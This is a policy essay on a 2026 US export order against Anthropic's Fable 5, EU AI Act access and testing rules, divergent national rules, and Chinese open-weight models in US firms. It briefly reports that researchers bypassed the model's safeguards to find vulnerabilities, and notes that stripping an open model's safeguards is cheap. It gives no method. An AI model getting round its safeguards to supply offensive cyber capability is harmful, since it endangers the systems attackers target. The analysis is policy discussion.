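The concern was that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model to find software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the government's position, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the method gave people the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and the order was a last resort. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites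 a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the weakness narrow and the flaws it exposed minor. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, none could launch a new frontier model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect.

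Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same material, and several, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. If the tests are right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from Chinese intelligence, which could already get it from a Chinese model.

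The government may have worried less about those few flaws than about what someone might find next. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, restricted by safeguards, and Anthropic expects people to eventually find broader ways around such safeguards. That would be a serious reason for caution, but officials never published evidence that anyone was close to a broader method. Anthropic also reports that the government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

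Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. Two weeks later, however, officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The request suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

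### Is using a model an export?

Commerce based the order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which let the department send a company an "is informed" letter. The letter privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

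The letter cited two provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

To defend the order, Commerce would have to show that the model is controlled "technology", that letting someone use it is an export, and that a rule about a few countries can support a ban on all foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls each of these claims new.

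Model weights fit the definition of technology best, since anyone who has them can run the model. Sending the weights to Paris would clearly be an export. Showing them to a foreign employee in San Francisco could also count, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a customer who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not the weights.

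Commerce's past practice supports the critics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

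Commerce's best reply would be to argue that if foreigners can reconstruct much of a model by questioning it, giving them access is close to giving them the technology. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using this technique, called distillation, to copy Claude. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that the rules don't treat giving ordinary finished software to a foreigner in America as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code.

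Another argument is that the model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a detailed answer about attacking a network might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but it would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers, which was the point in dispute. It would also have to specify which controlled items the answers helped people develop or use, and the letter listed none.

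The last step is the weakest. The risk that Chinese or Russian intelligence might obtain a model is a reason to restrict access from China and Russia, but it is much harder to see how that risk justifies requiring a licence for a hospital in Lyon, unless Commerce can show that anyone abroad might pass the model on.

Rozenshtein still considered the legal basis "plausible" when he wrote on 15 June, before the letter became public. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The courts may never decide the question, because the government lifted the order a week later, which gave the company most of what it had sued for.

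### How access returned

The Next Web reported on 25 June that Brussels had to negotiate with the White House as well as with Anthropic (*Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for chosen partners, including their foreign employees. Bove counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among these partners.

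Anthropic meanwhile trained an additional filter, which blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, so Europeans went without it no longer than Americans did.

On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer to give ENISA access to Mythos 5 "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA therefore seems to have lost an offer rather than a working model, although some reports had described the US export order as cutting the agency off. Anthropic said at the time that it was still coordinating with the US government about giving more US and foreign partners access.

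At a European Parliament hearing on 14 July, members pressed Anthropic on its dependence on Washington. Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, said the company wanted a "sustainable framework" with the US government that would make access more predictable for customers abroad. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy and was unhappy to get Greenberg instead.

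On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

News reports disagree about how long ENISA waited because they start counting at different points:

- BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives five months, which goes back to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.
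- Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June.
- Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also gives three months, but counts from Anthropic's offer of access.

ENISA, Europe's cybersecurity agency, went five months without a model of this kind and waited three months for this version. Techzine reports that it still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

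The export order was in force for 18 days, about a fifth of the shorter wait. It may have affected access indirectly for longer, because Anthropic kept consulting the US government about foreign partners after 30 June. But ENISA and Anthropic also had to agree on how to protect the model, and they had not done so when the order arrived. The public record doesn't show whether those talks or the consultations with the US government took up more of the summer.

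### Does a restricted release place a model on the EU market?

Under the Commission's guidelines, the model behind Mythos 5 was fairly clearly on the EU market, even if no European organisation had received the restricted version. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the public in Europe, and the guidelines would treat the two as one model.

It is harder to tell whether the AI Act's duties applied to Mythos Preview. While only organisations outside the EU had the model, Anthropic had a good argument that they did not. That changed if the French and German organisations that joined in June used the model in their own countries, because giving even a single customer free access can count as placing a model on the market.

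Anthropic could argue that Glasswing was a form of testing. In the spring, CMS thought the company could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That argument was more convincing in April than in June, because by June the partners weren't testing the model. They were using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software, as a customer would use a finished product.

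It might also matter whether Anthropic supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives a free tool to other companies, some of which already buy its products, would struggle to show that it was acting non-commercially. Supplying even a few European firms is probably enough.

The EU also encourages this route, as its code of practice lists limiting access to vetted users among the ways to reduce a model's risks. But if the release counts as market placement, a developer that has signed the code must finish its risk assessment before the first European partner gets the model, rather than waiting until the public launch.

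### Could the AI Office demand access?

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could request access to models but not require it. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once its powers took effect, IAPP reported.

According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office normally starts by requesting documents. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or to the source code. Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing access at 1% of worldwide turnover, but CMS gives 3%, which matches Article 101 of the Act.

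The Act now lets the office demand access to a model on the EU market, but only to evaluate it. The office could not use this power to get Mythos for a German bank that wanted to check its software, or to give ENISA a permanent security tool. European organisations that want to use a restricted model still need the developer's agreement.

An American export order could also leave a developer unable to comply with both American and European law. The AI Office's staff are foreigners under US law. If the June order had still been in force in August and the office had demanded access to Mythos 5, Anthropic would have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to provide it.

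It isn't clear whether the new powers played any part in ENISA's access. The Commission credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, and no public account mentions a formal demand. But ENISA got access within six weeks of the powers taking effect, so the possibility of a demand may have helped. The Commission has also been preparing a more cooperative route. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the July hearing that the EU's new plan on cybersecurity and AI contains "a blueprint to organize access to the models", including the choice of trusted users.

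*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the EU should be able to evaluate dangerous cyber abilities itself instead of asking a private company for permission. More staff and equipment would help with that and make developers more confident about sharing a model. But they would not have helped during the 18 days when Anthropic had no permission to share Mythos 5 with foreigners.

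### The order compared with a testing law

A testing law and an export order can both take a model away from its users, but they work quite differently.

| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Criteria | Risk to national security, with no published test for models | Breach of the Act's duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk |
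| Warning | Informal requests, then a letter with immediate effect | Usually information requests and a dialogue first |
| What it can require | A licence before any foreigner uses the model | Safety measures, or withdrawal from the EU market |
| Where users lose the model | Worldwide, in this case | The EU |
| Appeal | Narrow review in American courts | The EU courts |

Commerce had not set a test that Anthropic could have passed to avoid the June order. The company negotiated for two weeks, added a filter and made promises about future models before the government lifted the controls. Another developer would not know how strong its safeguards had to be to avoid a similar order.

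Companies also have much more scope to challenge a Commission decision than a US export order. They can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, which can also cancel or reduce a fine. The American export statute excludes the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. Companies can still bring narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech's suit was of this kind. Anthropic could also have applied for a licence, but the department that imposed the requirement would have decided the application.

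Speed is the main argument for the American approach. If a model were about to help criminals attack hospitals, a government would want to stop it the same day, and a procedure that begins with requests for documents could take months. California's and New York's disclosure laws would not have allowed the government to stop the model at all.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Days before the June order, Amodei had called for such a power, guided by outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. The company complained that the order had neither safeguard. A statute could combine speed with both, for instance by allowing an immediate suspension that lapses unless officials publish their evidence and defend it before a judge.

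### American controls after June

The June letter applied to one company, and no general rule replaced it when it was lifted. Mayer Brown saw two ways to interpret the letter. On the broad reading, Commerce now regards letting foreigners use any powerful model as an export, which would affect most American cloud and AI companies. On the narrow reading, Commerce was reacting to the offensive cyber abilities of these two models. The firm suggested that Commerce could clear this up by publishing a control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance which models needed a licence.

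In the following weeks, the US government relied more on agreements with individual companies. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious weaknesses quickly, and set aside computing power for official research.

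These arrangements build on the voluntary review in the executive order of 2 June. But after Fable 5, a developer thinking of refusing knows that Commerce may send another letter. The result is, in effect, pre-release testing that no law requires, and foreign customers have no say in it even though it can determine when they get a model.

Europeans still have some access for now. By September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing restricted or new models from both companies. Three months earlier, the US Commerce Department had demanded a licence for every foreigner who wanted to use Fable.

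## Do divergent rules split the world's supply of models?

The June export order cut foreigners off from two models for 18 days. Testing laws could divide the world's supply more gradually, if developers decided that complying wasn't worth the trouble in some markets. They could also lead developers to treat every market alike.

### Two predictions

The more optimistic prediction is that developers will follow the strictest rule everywhere. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can set standards for other countries' markets without their cooperation. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for this:

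- a consumer market so large that companies can't afford to leave it
- regulators with enough expertise and power to turn market size into influence
- the political will to adopt strict rules
- a target that can't move away, since consumers stay where they are but capital can go elsewhere
- production that a company can't easily divide between markets.

Bradford thinks the last condition, that companies can't divide production between markets, explains the most. The obstacle may be legal, as when companies can't complete a global merger in one country because another blocks it. It may be technical, as when a company can't separate its European data from the rest. Or it may be economic, as when a company could make two versions but would save money by making one. Where all five conditions hold, Bradford expects companies to follow the stricter regulator's rules everywhere.

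The pessimistic prediction is that developers will leave strict markets, as the British business secretary feared when he rejected mandatory testing. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, fit both predictions into one sequence of choices. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a separate version for Europe. Only selling the compliant product everywhere produces a Brussels effect. Some American firms have made separate versions in response to EU platform rules, redesigning only the services they offer in Europe, according to the Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

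Siegmann and Anderljung thought AI was fairly well suited to a Brussels effect. They estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and multinational companies dominate that market. They expected the effect to be more likely where compliance required "early forking", a change to a basic part of the system early in development. A company that also wanted a non-compliant version would then have to maintain two systems.

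They were writing about a draft of the AI Act that had no duties for frontier models, and the testing duties the EU later adopted don't fit the forking argument very well. A developer can test a finished model without changing it, so it doesn't need a second version and can use the results anywhere. Safeguards, however, can vary by place. If a test revealed a danger, the developer could change the model for everyone, or it could add a filter for users in Paris but not in Ohio.

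### When withholding pays

For any one market, a developer's choice between launching and withholding comes down to a simple comparison. It does better to withhold a model when

P < C + (q × F)

P is the profit the developer expects from offering the model in that market, before the costs on the right. C is the money it would spend on complying beyond what it would have spent anyway, q is the chance of a penalty despite its efforts, and F is the size of the penalty.

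Suppose the San Francisco company has a worldwide turnover of €5 billion and expects €300 million in profit from offering a new model in the EU for a year. The table compares two rules, and all figures are invented.

| Invented figures | Rule A: a test that works for every market | Rule B: retraining without certain personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Expected EU profit (P) | €300m | €300m |
| Full cost of complying | €20m | €280m |
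| Part the company would spend anyway | €15m | €0 |
| Added cost (C) | €5m | €280m |
| Penalty (F) | €150m | €200m |
| Chance of a penalty (q) | 2% | 20% |
| Expected penalty (q × F) | €3m | €40m |
| Added cost plus expected penalty | €8m | €320m |
| Better choice | Launch | Withhold |

Under Rule A, the company would launch in any market where it expected to earn more than €8 million. Even if nobody else required the test and the EU launch had to cover the full €20 million, the total cost would be only €23 million. Under Rule B, the company would lose €20 million by launching.

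If the company had known about Rule B before training, it could have left out the data and sold one version everywhere. Suppose that cleaning the data costs €30 million and that the slightly weaker model earns €30 million less outside Europe. With the same expected penalty, the total cost of launching in Europe is €100 million, and the company launches there. A rule that keeps a finished model out of Europe could therefore still produce a Brussels effect, by leading the developer to train its next model to the European standard for all markets.

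A company might also launch without complying, as the missing training summaries suggest some have. Under Rule B, that would save the €280 million but make a penalty more likely. If the chance rose to 60%, the expected penalty would be €120 million, still well below the year's profit. But a regulator could order the company to stop. If the order came after two months, the company would have earned only about €50 million.

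This comparison helps explain why testing duties may cause less withholding than the other laws. Data protection law can affect what a model is trained on, which is expensive to change afterwards. Interoperability duties under the DMA require a gatekeeper to spend engineering time and to give rivals access to something that makes its own product attractive. The gatekeeper can avoid this by withholding one feature while still selling the phone, so P is only the extra profit from that feature. A developer can't avoid testing a model by withholding one product if it already offers that model in Europe through another.

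P can also be small for a new frontier model. If most European subscribers would keep paying for the old model, the San Francisco company might gain only €60 million by launching the new one in Europe. That would still be more than enough to justify a launch under Rule A, but a modest increase in legal risk would matter more than it would with a larger P.

### Costs outside the testing budget

Even if the arithmetic is right, its figures can be disputed. The cost of running a test is easy to estimate, but a developer may worry more about what happens afterwards. The Act's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €4.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €150 billion, however little it earned in Europe. If its lawyers put the chance of the full fine at 10%, the expected penalty would be €450 million, more than the €300 million the San Francisco company hoped to earn.

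Lawyers can't estimate that chance with much confidence, because the Court of Justice has not interpreted the model rules. A developer could do every test it thought necessary and still learn years later that the Commission expected something else. Any documents or source code it gave the AI Office could also leak, and they could be worth far more to a competitor or an attacker than the developer had spent on the tests.

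Meta has made part of this argument. When it refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties for model developers" and to measures beyond the scope of the Act, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Meta gave its Llama models away, so it earned little directly from offering them in Europe, while its worldwide turnover exposed it to very large fines. Based on the comparison, such a company would withhold models more often than one that sells subscriptions. Meta did have the highest rate of delayed and withheld models in GovAI's study, though mainly before the AI Act's duties applied.

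The cost of testing is a poor measure of the cost of a testing law, as the objection says. But the companies most exposed to large fines and forced disclosure have mostly stayed in the EU. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have enormous turnovers and closely guarded methods, and all three signed the EU's code of practice. Meta withheld no public model from the EU in early 2026. It is still unknown how any of them would react to a large fine or a demand for source code.

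### Who signed the code of practice

The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act's duties on AI models. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole code.

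| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and 12 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and other large Chinese developers |

Many of the 21 signatories are small companies with no model near the systemic-risk threshold, so signing the safety chapter requires almost nothing of them. The signatures of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are better evidence than the total, because all three develop frontier models and have to apply that chapter.

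xAI's choice is the most revealing. It announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, and Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies outside the code don't get the legal certainty that signatories do. In the announcement, quoted in The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety". It called the copyright chapter an overreach. So xAI accepted the chapter with the demanding tests and rejected the one about training data, which is what the comparison would lead one to expect.

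Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta must show by other means that it complies with all its duties, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. Some of the absent Chinese developers may also comply in other ways, but their missing training summaries make that less likely.

### Is the overlap a Brussels effect?

A developer that follows the code has already done much of what California and New York require. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments, including the code, six American state bills and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the model's risks. Developers may usually redact commercially sensitive parts before publishing, which partly addresses the concern about revealing secrets.

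In May 2024, more than a year before the EU finished its code, leading AI companies had already signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which contain the same four elements. CSIS concludes that the modest state bills, which resembled what the industry was already doing, became law while the most demanding ones failed. Governments may therefore have copied the companies as much as they influenced them. If so, developers are complying everywhere because the rules require something close to their existing practice, and a stricter rule might not spread in the same way.

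It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act influences developers' new commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges and permission to publish what they find. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei wanted has been EU law since August 2025, and that Amodei didn't mention Europe. The Act could still have influenced his promise, but it lets a provider evaluate its own model, so letting outsiders in goes further than the law requires.

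There is some evidence that the EU AI Act influences companies in general. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cited the Act in their governance disclosures, 47% were headquartered outside the EU.

The effect is small, and the foundation itself describes it as "not yet broad-based". Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or roughly 205 companies, cited the Act. About 96 of them were non-EU companies, which is 3% of the whole sample. Many of these may have to follow the Act anyway, since it also applies to foreign companies that sell AI in Europe, although Hajdari's article suggests otherwise. A company can also cite a law in its annual report without changing what it does.

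The academic article *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* concludes that it is too early to tell from the evidence whether the Act has set a worldwide standard. For frontier testing, a convincing case would be a developer that changed a model for users outside the EU because of a danger it found in a test only the EU required. No developer has publicly described such a case.

### Chinese models inside American companies

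Chinese open-weight models have spread widely in the United States. This suggests that differing rules have not yet divided the world into separate markets where companies use only their own country's models.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on this trend. Their staff had obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them could take six months.

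Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Airbnb runs its copies of the models on servers in the United States. No testing law prevented the companies from using the models, and they had little reason to consult one because the American state laws impose duties on the developer. According to the chairmen, businesses chose the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

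The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought for its low price. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. A model could be harder to trace than a radio mast, because a company can download it once, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also warn that a model's training may affect its behaviour in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

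*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want to bar Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to support American open-weight models. According to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the inquiry examined whether American businesses have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. These recommendations are not law, and they stop short of a general ban, which Washington had not imposed by October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). If Congress adopted these recommendations, Airbnb could probably keep its assistant, but a Pentagon contractor could not use the same model for government work.

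Beijing could also restrict the supply of Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access, partly out of concern for national security. A limit could stop foreigners from getting the next version of Qwen, but it couldn't remove the copies that Airbnb already has. Both governments are therefore considering measures that could divide the market, for reasons of security and industrial policy rather than because their tests differ.

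### Four layers of supply

How divided the market looks depends on which kind of product one counts.

People in the West can choose from nearly the same public models wherever they live. Delays to European releases, probably due mostly to data protection law, have become rarer. Some open-weight licences still exclude Europeans, but most of these models have close substitutes.

Product features are more divided by region than models are. Siegmann and Anderljung guessed in 2022 that much of the DMA would not spread abroad, because companies could cheaply offer a different service in Europe. Their guess has held up well so far. Apple has sold iPhones without Siri AI in the EU rather than open the assistant to rivals worldwide or withdraw its phones from the EU. Such differences could become common even if every developer released every model everywhere on the same day.

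Access to restricted cyber models depends on the organisation as much as on the country, since a bank in Ohio that isn't on Anthropic's list has no more access than one in Lyon. The US government can also override the developer's choice, as its June order showed. CEPS (2026) offers the optimistic reading that giving people who defend computer systems first access, as with Mythos, could become a norm for dangerous models.

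That norm would help only for a while. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that a new open-weight model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Restricting access to models may therefore keep the newest abilities from most Europeans for some months, but not for years. Defenders who were left off the access list may also face attackers who can use an open model with similar abilities.

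Mainland China is the only place where the split in public chatbots is nearly complete, because both Chinese controls and the American developers' own policies keep the best-known services out. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China's rules to have little effect on products elsewhere, since companies often make a separate version for China anyway. Apple did this with Apple Intelligence. Open weights still move into and out of China.

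Testing rules have a clear part only in the Chinese case, where the security assessment is one barrier among several.

### Recognising each other's tests

Governments could reduce the burden of differing rules by accepting one another's tests. This practice, called mutual recognition, is common for physical goods. Siegmann and Anderljung mention New Zealand, which has written the EU's CE safety mark into its own rules, so products carrying the mark can skip further checks.

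Mutual recognition has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, a laboratory in California tests a model against the EU's requirements and the AI Office accepts the result. The developer doesn't have to repeat the tests in Europe, though the rules stay different. In the stronger version, the EU would accept a model that meets California's requirements as safe enough for Europe. Most existing agreements for goods are of the weaker kind, and even those can be slow to take effect. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998, but the part covering inspections of medicine factories came fully into use only in 2019.

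The main obstacle for frontier models is that governments test for different things. According to CSIS, the American bills deal with catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, whereas the EU also includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. China's assessment covers whether a model's answers are politically acceptable. The AI Office could not use a good result on biological weapons to assess manipulation, and the Chinese authorities would have little use for it.

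Even where the risks are the same, governments may have no standard test result to recognise. California lets each developer write its own framework, and the EU's code also leaves much to the developer. Two companies could both report that they had tested for dangerous biological capabilities when their tests were quite different. Governments also disagree about who should do the testing. Legislators in New York and California put mandatory outside checks into their bills and then removed them, while Illinois kept its audit requirement.

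A narrower agreement looks more feasible. The EU, Britain and the United States all worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the British and American institutes already test for them. The AI Office could accept their results on those two risks and ask the developer for separate evidence on manipulation and rights. The institutes would first have to agree on methods and on how to share findings that could help an attacker. They would also need some trust that a government wouldn't cut off access to the model during testing, which may be harder to establish after June.

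Recognition would do little for Europeans waiting for a feature. It would lower the added cost of testing, which is already small for a large developer, but it wouldn't change the data protection and interoperability rules. Small developers would gain more, because the same €20 million test would cost them a much larger share of their profit.

Accepting other governments' test results might matter most to Britain. A developer expects to earn less there than in the EU, so a test that only Britain required would give it more reason to stay away than an EU test would. If Parliament accepted results developers had already produced for Brussels or Washington, it could require testing at little extra cost to them. That would remove much of Reynolds's reason for refusing, but Britain would then rely on other countries to decide what the tests should look for.
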